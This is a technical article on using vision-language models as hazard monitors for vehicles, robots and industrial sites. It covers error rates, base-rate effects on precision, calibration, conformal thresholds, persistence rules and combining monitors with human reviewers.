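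Cosmos-Reason1, an NVIDIA model with 7 billion parameters, received five frames from a five-second window and answered in 0.485 seconds on a fast graphics card. On practice clips for the British driving theory test, it caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but flagged 84 of 180 normal windows, a specificity of 53%. At one check a second, that would mean 28 false alarms a minute. Requiring several alerts in a row before a handover would reduce false alarms, but it would leave less warning time and wouldn't help when the object triggering the false alerts stays in view.

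In their safety analysis, the researchers require at least 80% precision and 90% recall. The system reached 82.8% precision on still photographs, which they say meets the precision goal. But 79% of those photographs showed damaged roads, so flagging every photograph would have given 79% precision. On video, precision was 38%.

The still-photograph result also came from a compressed version of the model, which used a four-bit format called NF4. On video, this version caught only 7 of the 66 hazards, while an eight-bit version caught 50. Builders often compress models to fit them into a vehicle or camera, so they need to repeat the recall test on the compressed version, with the kind of footage the monitor will receive. Runwal and colleagues conclude that their observer must not be the only safety layer.

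A monitor that checks only the road can't tell whether the vehicle is already responding correctly. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, November 2026) also checks the vehicle's actions. It uses Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters. The model first receives a short video clip that ends before the vehicle reacts, and outputs whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a description of what the vehicle did and compares the two.

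In one clip, a billboard above a motorway showed a stop sign. The model answered that a driver should continue, because the sign was only a picture. The vehicle had instead braked from about 45 mph to a standstill, so the monitor reported an anomaly.

The test used 235 computer-generated clips. The monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong actions, compared with 59 when the same model watched the video and answered a single question. False alarms rose from 9 to 15 among the 125 correct actions. The two-step version also received the vehicle's motion and an explicit rule for judging it, so the comparison itself may not have produced the gain. The researchers also chose part of the prompt from more than 30 wordings they had tried on the same clips, so the gain might be smaller on new clips.

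Nearly all the difficulty lies in the first step. When the model's expectation was right, it made the comparison correctly in 180 of 181 cases, and a few lines of code could make the same comparison. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions. It caught only 19 of 40 failures to react to an unusual hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane, though these failures are usually more dangerous.

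The comparison rule would also miss a vehicle that carried on when it should have slowed, because it treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible. The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds to answer on a data-centre processor, so the method is useful for reviewing recorded drives but too slow to intervene during a drive.

### Signals from inside a robot

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements. A monitor can use the model's internal numbers to detect trouble before a camera shows it. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads these numbers from the model's last layer and estimates how likely the robot is to fail its task. Reading them takes less than a millisecond.

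The network learned from successful and failed runs labeled only by outcome. In simulation, its AUC on tasks outside the training set averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative method. It raised alerts when a robot arm missed an object but still made the placing motion, when an object slipped from the gripper, and when the robot froze.

A run that fails at the end may go well for most of its length, and *SAFE* trains on all of it as failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, let the network find the bad moments. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, their training penalty is

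$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the failure score at time $t$ and $m$ is a margin. Only the highest score in each run counts. With a margin of 0.5, peaks of 0.6 in the failed run and 0.4 in the successful one give a penalty of 0.3, while peaks of 0.9 and 0.2 give none. A second penalty pushes the scores after the sharpest rise in a failed run above the scores before it, so that the alert comes close to the moment when things go wrong.

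On a real robot arm, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 91% on unfamiliar cube tasks and 97% on unfamiliar kitchen tasks. The better version of *SAFE*, an older method, reached 80% and 88%. On familiar cube tasks, *SAFE* was slightly ahead, with 99% against 97%.

Park and colleagues also compared their detector, Hide-and-Seek, with a camera monitor based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. In simulation, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 84% and took 0.001 seconds per step, while the VLM had 71% and took 2.3 seconds. The speed advantage is clear, but the accuracy comparison is less fair because Hide-and-Seek had trained on the robot's own failures and the VLM had not. The test also counted a run as failed if the VLM flagged even one frame. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of frames, with independent errors, would misclassify 63% of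 successful 100-frame runs as failures.

These detectors are suited to catching failures in the robot's own task, which the gripper or arm may hide from a camera, but much less suited to catching dangers around the robot. Both learn from whether the robot completed its task, so a run counts as a success even if the robot swung a knife past somebody's face before putting it in the drawer. Such examples would teach the detector not to raise an alarm. An operator can at least ask a camera-based VLM about a person, a spill or smoke. The VLM also works on a forklift with a human driver, or on a commercial robot whose maker doesn't give access to its internals.

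Collecting failed runs also takes a lot of work. The real-robot test of *SAFE* used 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. A builder who has the resources for both could use the internal detector to detect failed movements and the VLM to monitor the surroundings.

### Why a second model may add little

Suppose two models each miss 20% of hazards. If their misses are independent, only 4% of hazards get past both. If they miss the same hazards, the pair still misses 20%, even though the site is paying for a second model.

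In Zhou's excavator test, InternVL3.5 raised an alert on every picture, including all those where Qwen2.5-VL raised a false alarm. Requiring both models to agree would therefore not have removed any of Qwen2.5-VL's false alarms.

Models with different names can also be closely related. NVIDIA built Cosmos-Reason1 by training Qwen2.5-VL further on robotics data, as Runwal and colleagues explain, so pairing the two would mean using much the same model twice. Even unrelated models learn from similar pictures and captions, so they may make the same errors. When asked an open question, all five models that Orooje and colleagues tested invented between 45% and 62% of the hazards they reported, although these averages don't show whether the models made errors on the same photographs.

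Asking one model several times helps even less. A majority vote removes random variation, but not an error that the model makes every time. In the construction study, five votes cut invented hazards only from 34% to 28%. When Adejumo and colleagues asked three times what the driver should do, the majority answer was right for 66 of 80 clips, compared with 68 for a single answer.

Asking the same model a different question may produce more independent errors than asking a different model. Adejumo and colleagues tested a single question and a two-step variant on 235 clips. The single question gave 60 wrong answers and the variant gave 42. Their counts of the answers that the variant corrected, or changed from right to wrong, imply that both were wrong on only 16 clips, close to the total of about 13 expected if the errors were unrelated.

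The builder still has to decide what to do when the two answers conflict, as they did on 70 clips. The outside critic described earlier also relied on a new question, which was whether a finished report had left anything out.

A site can run both monitors on the same staged hazards to measure how often they miss the same ones. If the first misses 12 of 60 and the second catches 9 of those 12, the second is worth having. If the second catches only one or two of them, the money would be better spent on a sensor that works differently, such as a laser scanner, which supplies its own light and so can work when it is too dark for cameras.

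### Choosing an addition and a primary safeguard

The table shows the effect of each addition in its own test. Because the tests differed, the percentages can't be used to rank the additions.

| Addition | Model and date | Measured result | Time | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs and checklist (Orooje and colleagues) | GPT-4V, size unpublished, September 2026 | Precision 45% to 94%, recall 66% to 90% | 3.6 s per picture | Rare types of hazard, blurred scenes |
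| Description in layers (Brusnicki and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, size unpublished, 2025 | Recall 62% to 90% | 17.8 s per picture | Hazards that depend on movement |
| Cheap filter (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, 2025 | Processing time 14.6 to 0.69 hours | about 0.02 s per frame | Static hazards; over half of anomalous frames |
| Road observer (Runwal and colleagues) | Cosmos-Reason1, 7 billion, 2026 | 77% recall, 53% specificity | 0.5 s per check | 15 of 66 hazards |
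| Check of the vehicle's action (Adejumo and colleagues) | Qwen3.8, 27 billion, November 2026 | Recall 54% to 77%, specificity 93% to 88% | about 47 s per clip | Failures to slow down |
| Robot's internal signals (Park and colleagues) | Small network reading the OpenVLA robot model, 2026 | Balanced accuracy 84%, against 71% for a VLM | 0.001 s per step | Dangers unrelated to the robot's task |

Even with these additions, a VLM is not fit to be the only safeguard on a dangerous machine. When the hazard depends on position or distance and the machine has to stop within about a second, a simpler device is the better primary safeguard. One example is a light curtain, which projects a row of infrared beams across an opening and stops the machine when anything breaks a beam.

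Suppose a person walks towards a machine at 1.4 m/s and the machine needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A light curtain that reacts in 0.03 seconds has to be at least 0.46 m from the machine. A VLM that waits up to a second for a frame and takes half a second to answer would have to monitor a boundary about 2.5 m from the machine, and it would have to be right almost every time.

A light curtain needs a fixed boundary, so a moving truck or robot needs a distance sensor linked to its brake instead. Either device may stop the machine for a cardboard box as readily as for a person, and neither can detect a missing helmet or a badly stacked load. The VLM can check for those, and for problems the simpler device can't report, such as a pallet left in front of the sensor.

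## Setting the alert threshold when hazards are rare

Hazards made up half the scenes in some of the tests described so far, but they may appear in only one in a thousand scenes, or fewer, from a working camera. Even if a monitor's recall and specificity stay the same at the site, its precision falls sharply. The alert threshold has to account for how rare hazards are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm.

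### Precision at a real hazard rate

Suppose a monitor judges $N$ scenes and a share $\pi$ of them, the prevalence, contains a hazard. With recall $R$, it raises $R\pi N$ correct alerts. With specificity $s$, it raises $(1-s)(1-\pi)N$ false alarms. Precision is the correct share of all alerts, so $N$ cancels out:

$$P = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

On Zhou's unedited excavator photographs, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters had 93% recall and 11% specificity. Half of those photographs showed violations, so about half of its alerts were right. If one scene in 1,000 contained a hazard, about one alert in 960 would be right at the same recall and specificity (0.00093 / (0.00093 + 0.88911)).

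The same formula in terms of odds shows how much an alert is worth:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{1-s}$$

For Qwen, the last factor is 0.93 / 0.89, or 1.04, so an alert makes a hazard only about 4% more likely. The factor would have to be 999 for half the alerts to be right at this prevalence. With 93% recall, that requires a specificity of about 99.91%.

Even 99.9% specificity isn't enough for a large site. A monitor that checks a camera every three seconds makes 28,800 checks a day, so at that specificity it raises about 29 false alarms a day. Across 100 cameras, it raises 2,880 a day, or one every 30 seconds. If each camera recorded one real hazard a day and the monitor detected all of them, about 3% of the alerts would be correct.

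Security researchers have long known about this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. Test sets still hide the problem because anomalies are common in them. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) examined four public surveillance collections in which between 6% and 82% of the test frames were anomalous.

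The detectors Rashidi tested compare each frame with normal footage and are not VLMs. With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, they raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour at 10 frames per second on the scene they had learned and 32,456 on a new one. Flagging 90% of frames at random would raise about 32,400, so the detectors did no better than chance on a new scene.

A buyer should ask for the number of false alarms per camera per day and the hours of footage used to measure it. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) reports no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours for a detector of camera tampering. With so little footage, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 7.9 per camera per day. To show at the same confidence level that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per camera per day, a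 site needs about three camera-days of varied, uneventful footage with no false alarms.

### A score fine enough for an alarm budget

A site can raise the alert threshold until the number of false alarms falls to a level it can tolerate. This works only if the monitor's scores differ enough from scene to scene. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 56% for one scene and 94% for another, it writes "Yes" for both, and no threshold on the written answer can separate them.

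Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, measured the loss on two public collections of surveillance and other video. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in August 2026. They took two scores from the same model output, the most probable answer and the average of all permitted answers weighted by their probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the weighted average is the probability of "Yes". The table gives the share of anomalous frames caught with each score within a limit on false alarms.

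| False alarms allowed, share of normal frames | UCF-Crime: written answer | UCF-Crime: probabilities | XD-Violence: written answer | XD-Violence: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 43.6% | 7.6% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 57.9% | 24.5% | 66.5% |

The probabilities are clearly better, but in the first row the models still caught at most a sixth of the anomalous frames, even with 288 false alarms in 28,800 checks. Song and Lee also chose the thresholds using the test labels, so a site that has to choose its threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

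Asking for a finer rating doesn't solve the problem. On UCF-Crime, the models used only about 13 of the 91 possible ratings between 0.0 and 9.0. If a commercial service doesn't return token probabilities, a builder can ask the same question many times and calculate the share of "Yes" answers. On photographs of industrial products, 256 simulated answers came close to the probability score. But 256 queries per check are expensive, and the smallest nonzero share they can produce is 0.4%, which may be too coarse when hazards are rare.

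### When an alert is worth its cost

A builder can also derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a scene contains a hazard. An alert costs $C_{\text{false}}$ if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Silence costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ if there is one, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alert is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which gives

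$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a hazard probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This assumes that every correct alert prevents the harm. If only half of them do, alerting prevents half as much harm on average, so the threshold doubles to about 0.002.

The formula can justify using a very bad monitor. Suppose one of 1,000 scenes contains a hazard, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss. Never raising an alert gives a total penalty of 1,000, and always raising one gives 999. With Qwen's error rates on the excavator photographs, the expected penalty is 889 for false alarms and 70 for the 7% chance of a miss. The total of 959 is 4% lower than with no monitor, even though almost all of the monitor's alerts are false.

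People stop responding long before the 889th false alarm, so later false alarms are more costly than the first. A site therefore needs a limit on alerts per day as well as a cost-based threshold. If the limit forces the threshold well above 0.001, the site is accepting misses that are too costly by its own estimate and should look for a better monitor.

### Probabilities near one in a thousand

A threshold of 0.001 requires good calibration at very low probabilities. If a monitor gives a probability of 0.001 to scenes whose real risk is 0.0001, its alerts on those scenes will do ten times as much harm as they prevent. Checking calibration at this level takes a lot of footage, because only about ten in 10,000 scenes with a real risk of 0.001 contain a hazard, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate between 0.0005 and 0.0018.

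A test set with more hazards makes the check easier, but the builder has to convert the result. When only the prevalence changes, the odds of a hazard change in proportion to the prior odds:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{site}} = \text{odds}_{\text{test}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{site}}/(1-\pi_{\text{site}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

In a test where half the scenes are hazardous, a score that means a 50% risk means a risk of about 0.1% at a site with one hazard per 1,000 scenes. The builder can check the threshold around 50%, where examples are plentiful. The conversion fails if the safe scenes in the test are easier or harder to classify than the site's ordinary footage.

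The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. For hazard probabilities, the observed share of hazards replaces accuracy.

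A low ECE is weak evidence that a monitor can detect rare hazards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, although it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The problem is worse when hazards are rare. If one scene in 1,000 is hazardous and a monitor gives every scene a 1% risk, its ECE is only 0.009, but it would raise an alert on every scene if the threshold were 0.1%.

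The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a hazard and the outcome (1 for a hazard, 0 for none). It penalises a model that fails to separate hazardous scenes from safe ones, but safe scenes dominate the average when hazards are rare. A tester should therefore also report recall at the permitted number of false alarms.

A model's stated confidence is generally a worse guide to whether its answer is correct than its token probabilities. In July 2026, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous) compared the two on multiple-choice questions about food photographs. The average stated confidence of Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) stayed between 87% and 90% under all 19 conditions, including severe low light, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%.

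Ferdous then measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On clean pictures, stated confidence scored 49% and token probability 92%, but only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so these scores depend on a single error. The comparison is fairer under strong glare, which produced about 13 errors. Stated confidence scored 69% there and token probability 91%. In severe low light, neither was much use, with stated confidence at 68% and token probability at 62%.

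Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks all confidences by one fitted factor. Fitting it on clean pictures cut the ECE on those pictures from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. A separate check for dark or blurred images is therefore safer than relying on the model to become less confident on them.

Overconfidence isn't limited to small models. According to Ferdous, Borszukovszki and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are unpublished, remained overconfident as noise, blur and compression degraded the images.

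The training method in *VL-Calibration* (2026) cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the method on the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that stated confidence was no more closely linked to what the model had seen or reasoned, with the link to visual evidence the weakest. No one seems to have published a test of any VLM's calibration at probabilities near 0.001, so a builder can't assume that a stated probability of 0.001 is accurate.

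### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without accurate probabilities. It uses only the order of the scores and works as follows.

1. Collect hazardous scenes that played no part in training the model or writing the prompt, for example 99 of them.
2. Run the monitor on each and record its hazard score.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$, for example 10%.
4. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and count up to position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down. Here that is the tenth score.
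5. Use that score as the threshold, and raise an alert on every scene that reaches it.

This works because the next hazardous scene, if it comes from the same source as the 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. The monitor misses the scene only if its score is among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. This assumes exchangeability, which means that the order in which the scenes arrived carries no information.

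A lower target miss rate requires more hazard examples. With 99 examples, a 1% target puts the threshold at the lowest score among them. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 examples, and with fewer, the guarantee holds only if the monitor raises an alert on everything.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of examples. With 30 staged approaches in the forklift aisle and a 10% target, the threshold is the third-lowest score. The expected miss rate is 9.7%, but about one such set in twenty would give a true miss rate of nearly 20% or more.

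The guarantee does not limit false alarms either. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed two open models with 8 billion parameters a simulated camera picture with the car's planned path drawn on it, and had them predict whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. They trained a small classifier on each model's internal numbers, set separate thresholds for safe and unsafe scenes, and gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one. They aimed to flag 90% of unsafe frames.

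| Model and method (October 2026) | Unsafe frames flagged | False alarms on safe frames |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, written answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, full method | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, written answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, full method | 88.4% | 44.5% |

In this test, where 16% of frames were unsafe, about a quarter of Qwen's alerts after calibration were correct. If one frame in 1,000 were unsafe, one alert in 580 would be correct. Calibration brought the monitor to the requested miss rate but couldn't make the model better at separating safe paths from unsafe ones. When the researchers used the model's own answer probabilities instead of the trained classifier, false alarms rose to more than 95% of safe frames.

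### How a changed site breaks the guarantee

The scenarios in that test differed from those used for calibration, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply. Without the extra weight for similar scenes, the method flagged only 77.5% of unsafe frames with Qwen and 80.5% with Cosmos. The full method flagged close to 90%, but Marques and colleagues warn that its results are sensitive to the settings for choosing similar scenes.

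Correlated frames are another problem. The 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated drives, so they provided far fewer independent examples. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) found a similar weakness in robots that follow written directions. Its method was calibrated on individual steps in familiar buildings, with the target that the set of allowed moves would include the correct one 90% of the time. In unfamiliar buildings, the rate was only 85% to 89% on one of the two datasets.

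The remedy was to use one score per route, taken from its worst step. This raised average coverage to 94–99% on the same collection, but the average set for one model grew from 2.6 possible moves to 6.7. Coverage of whole routes in unfamiliar buildings still met the target in only one of six combinations of model and collection. A builder of a safety monitor should likewise use one score per hazard, the highest one before the warning deadline, because one timely alert is enough.

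An acceptable average can also hide a type of hazard that the monitor always misses. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) calibrated CLIP and two similar picture-matching models on ordinary photographs and tested them on sketches. Overall coverage was about 86% against a 90% target, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the 1,000 classes and zero for the worst class. None of the measurements taken on the original photographs predicted which classes would fail.

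Calibrating on varied footage helps somewhat. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the recordings used to calibrate a robot-failure detector. On one real robot model, this raised the detector's AUC from 0.55 to 0.66. Its F1 score rose only from 0.748 to 0.753, below the 0.765 for always predicting failure. Adding the same variations to the training data as well brought F1 to 0.805. A site has to recalibrate with new examples if it moves a camera, changes its lighting or updates the model.

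### Waiting for a second or third alert

A persistence rule raises an alert only after $k$ of the last $n$ checks have found a hazard. If each check does so with probability $q$, independently of the others, the rule is satisfied with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^{j} (1-q)^{n-j}$$

If errors were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce false alarms in at least two of three checks only 0.03% of the time. But successive frames show nearly the same picture, so a reflection that looks like smoke now will probably look like smoke three seconds later. The table compares independent errors with a case in which half of the false alarms and half of the misses persist through all three checks. It assumes 28,800 checks a day, 90% recall per check and a hazard that stays visible for three checks. It counts every check at which the rule is satisfied, before software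 merges consecutive alerts.

| Rule | False alarms a day: independent | False alarms a day: half persist | Recall: independent | Recall: half persist | Minimum added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 288 | 288 | 99.9% | 95% | none |
| Two of three | 9 | 146 | 97% | 94% | 3 s |
| Three of three | 0.03 | 144 | 73% | 81% | 6 s |

If errors were independent, requiring two positive checks out of three would cut false alarms by a factor of 34 compared with alerting on a single positive check. When half of the errors persist from one check to the next, the same rule only halves false alarms. Requiring a third positive check in that case removes almost no more false alarms, lowers recall and delays the alert by another three seconds.

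Measured gains vary just as widely. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) used a trained fire and smoke detector, not a VLM. When the system required a detection to persist over several frames, false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to one. It detected 23 of 24 fires with this rule and all 24 without it. The system also filtered detections by confidence, size and colour, so the improvement can't be attributed to persistence alone. The test included only 25 harmless clips, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18% per clip.

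The same researchers combined readings of each licence plate from several frames, which raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 of 33. The software misread the other six in almost every frame.

In *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for a vehicle's 3D object detector improved only slightly when given extra frames. At 95% recall, its false-alarm rate fell from 83% with one frame to 77% with eight.

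A rule for switching the alert off is also useful. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) describes a system that starts an alert after a set number of positive frames in a short window and ends it only when the count falls below a second, lower limit. This prevents an ambiguous scene from triggering the alert repeatedly.

### Choosing the threshold for the forklift aisle

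The aisle's specification allows four false buzzers in an eight-hour shift. At one check per second, that is four in 28,800 checks, or a specificity of about 99.986% if every false alarm is separate. A two-of-three rule would add at least one second to the seven-second warning time, making it at least eight seconds. A truck and a pedestrian approaching each other at 3.4 m/s cover about 27 m in eight seconds. With the 2 m safety distance, the camera would need to have both in view when they are about 29 m apart, instead of 26 m.

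The site can choose the threshold by recording the monitor's scores with the buzzer off, first during ten ordinary shifts and then during staged approaches. Software can then test different thresholds and persistence rules on the recorded scores without querying the model again. Somebody has to check the would-be alerts from the ordinary shifts, because a few may be real hazards.

For each rule, the tester finds the lowest threshold that gives no more than 40 false alarms over the ten shifts, then counts how many staged approaches still trigger a warning in time. The tester must confirm the result on a new set of approaches, because the first set was used to choose the rule. If the monitor can catch nine in ten approaches only at a threshold that causes 30 false alarms a shift, no setting of this monitor meets the specification.

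## Adding human review and calculating the combined error rate

If no threshold keeps both false alarms and missed hazards within a site's limits, the site can set the threshold low and have a person check the alerts. A reviewer who sees only the alerts can reject false ones but can't catch hazards the monitor missed. A guard who independently watches the same cameras can catch some of those hazards, but will also raise some false alarms.

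### A reviewer who sees only alerts

Suppose a monitor raises an alert for 90% of hazards and a reviewer confirms 90% of the real alerts. Out of 100 hazards, 90 reach the reviewer, who confirms 81. If $R_M$ is the monitor's recall and $R_R$ is the share of real alerts that the reviewer confirms, their combined recall is

$$R = R_M \times R_R = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

Together, the monitor and the reviewer miss 19 hazards, nearly twice as many as the monitor alone. Ten of the 19 never appeared on the reviewer's screen, so even a perfect reviewer would only bring recall back to 90%. A tester has to measure $R_R$ on hazards that the monitor flagged. These are probably the clearer ones, so a test on general hazard pictures would give a different figure.

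Review also reduces false alarms. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of safe scenes and the reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of those alerts, 0.1% of safe scenes lead to a response.

Most responses may still be unnecessary after review. This reviewer confirms 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones, so confirmation multiplies the odds that an alert is real by nine. If one alert in 30 is real, the odds are 1 to 29 before review and 9 to 29 after confirmation. About 24% of confirmed alerts are then real, and the other 76% lead to unnecessary responses.

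### A guard who also watches the footage

In the other arrangement, a response follows if either the monitor or the guard raises the alarm, so a hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, cite earlier studies in which people inspecting construction scenes by eye missed up to half of the hazards. If the monitor misses 10%, the guard misses 50% and their errors are unrelated, the share that both miss is

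$$M = m_1 m_2 = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

Even a guard who misses half of all hazards would therefore halve the misses. The table also includes false alarms, assuming the guard raises one on 0.1% of safe scenes and all errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Hazards caught | False responses per 10,000 safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90% | 100 |
| Reviewer checks the monitor's alerts | 81% | 10 |
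| Guard also watches, no review | 95% | about 110 |
| Reviewer checks alerts and a guard also watches | 90.5% | about 20 |

In the last row, the guard makes up for the hazards that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The site catches about as many hazards as with the monitor alone and has a fifth of the false responses, but it has to pay two people.

### When both miss the same hazards

The monitor and the guard usually look at the same picture. If low sun hides a forklift from one, the other will probably miss it too, so their misses are correlated, like those of two similar models.

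To calculate the effect, let $X$ be 1 when the monitor misses a hazard and 0 when it doesn't, and let $Y$ be the same for the guard. The average of $XY$ is the share of hazards that both miss, $M$. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is $M - m_1 m_2$, and their standard deviations are $\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)}$ and $\sqrt{m_2(1-m_2)}$. Their correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which gives

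$$M = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If the monitor misses 10% of hazards and the guard misses 50%, both would miss 5% if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. Both then miss 9.5% of hazards, only slightly fewer than the 10% the monitor misses alone.

A correlation of 0.3 is close to the maximum possible here. The hazards that both the monitor and the reviewer miss are among those the monitor misses, so $M$ can't exceed 10% and $\rho$ can't exceed 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. The same correlation cancels a smaller share of the benefit of human review when the two miss rates are similar.

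| Monitor misses | Guard misses | Both miss, $\rho = 0$ | Both miss, $\rho = 0.1$ | Both miss, $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 7.8% | 11.5% |

The share of the monitor's misses that the guard catches is a more intuitive measure. In the first row, it falls from 50% with no correlation to 5% with a correlation of 0.3.

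Measuring this share takes many hazards that the monitor missed. Suppose a site stages 100 hazards, the monitor misses ten and the guard misses eight of those ten. The estimate for $M$ is 8%, but with only ten cases the guard's true miss rate on such hazards could be from 44% to 97%, which puts $M$ between 4.4% and 9.7%. Collecting 50 known misses from several tests and mixing them into the guards' ordinary footage would give a much better estimate.

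Giving the guard a different view of the scene may help more than adding another screen, because a worker standing in the forklift aisle isn't limited by the camera's glare or blind spots.

### What changes a person's error rate

The 90% and 50% in these examples vary with how long people have been watching, how often the alerts are real and what information the system shows them.

In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (Mackworth, 1948), volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that. This decline in detection matters more for a guard who waits for something to happen than for a reviewer who looks when an alert arrives. The studies of real work described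 earlier had conflicting results on whether the decline occurs there.

The rarity of real hazards among alerts is probably a bigger problem for reviewers. In the luggage experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, described earlier, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. If reviewers behave similarly, lowering the monitor's threshold can reduce combined recall, the share of hazards that the monitor flags and the reviewer confirms. Suppose a monitor with a high threshold catches 80% of hazards and half of its alerts are real. The reviewer confirms 93% of the real ones, so combined recall is 74%. A lower threshold might raise the monitor's recall to 95% while only one alert in a hundred is real. The reviewer then confirms 70% of the real ones, and combined recall falls to 67%.

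People also respond less when most alarms are false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were true. A student who responds to a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell which are true will, on average, miss three quarters of the true ones.

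Zhou and Liao propose lowering the alert threshold when an operator's brain activity suggests that they are recognising hazards poorly. They recorded the brain activity of 70 construction workers with an electrode cap while showing them 120 photographs, half of hazardous scenes and half of the same scenes with the hazard corrected. The experiment tested whether the signals could identify weak performers, but not whether extra alerts would help them. Since most of the extra alerts would be false, I would not expect much from this without a trial.

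In the experiment, the workers judged 30 of the pictures a second time, and the researchers excluded five people who contradicted themselves on more than half of these. A site can easily check its own reviewers' consistency the same way, by showing them old alerts again.

Over-trust causes people to miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and to follow the aid's instructions when they are wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of responses followed it, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

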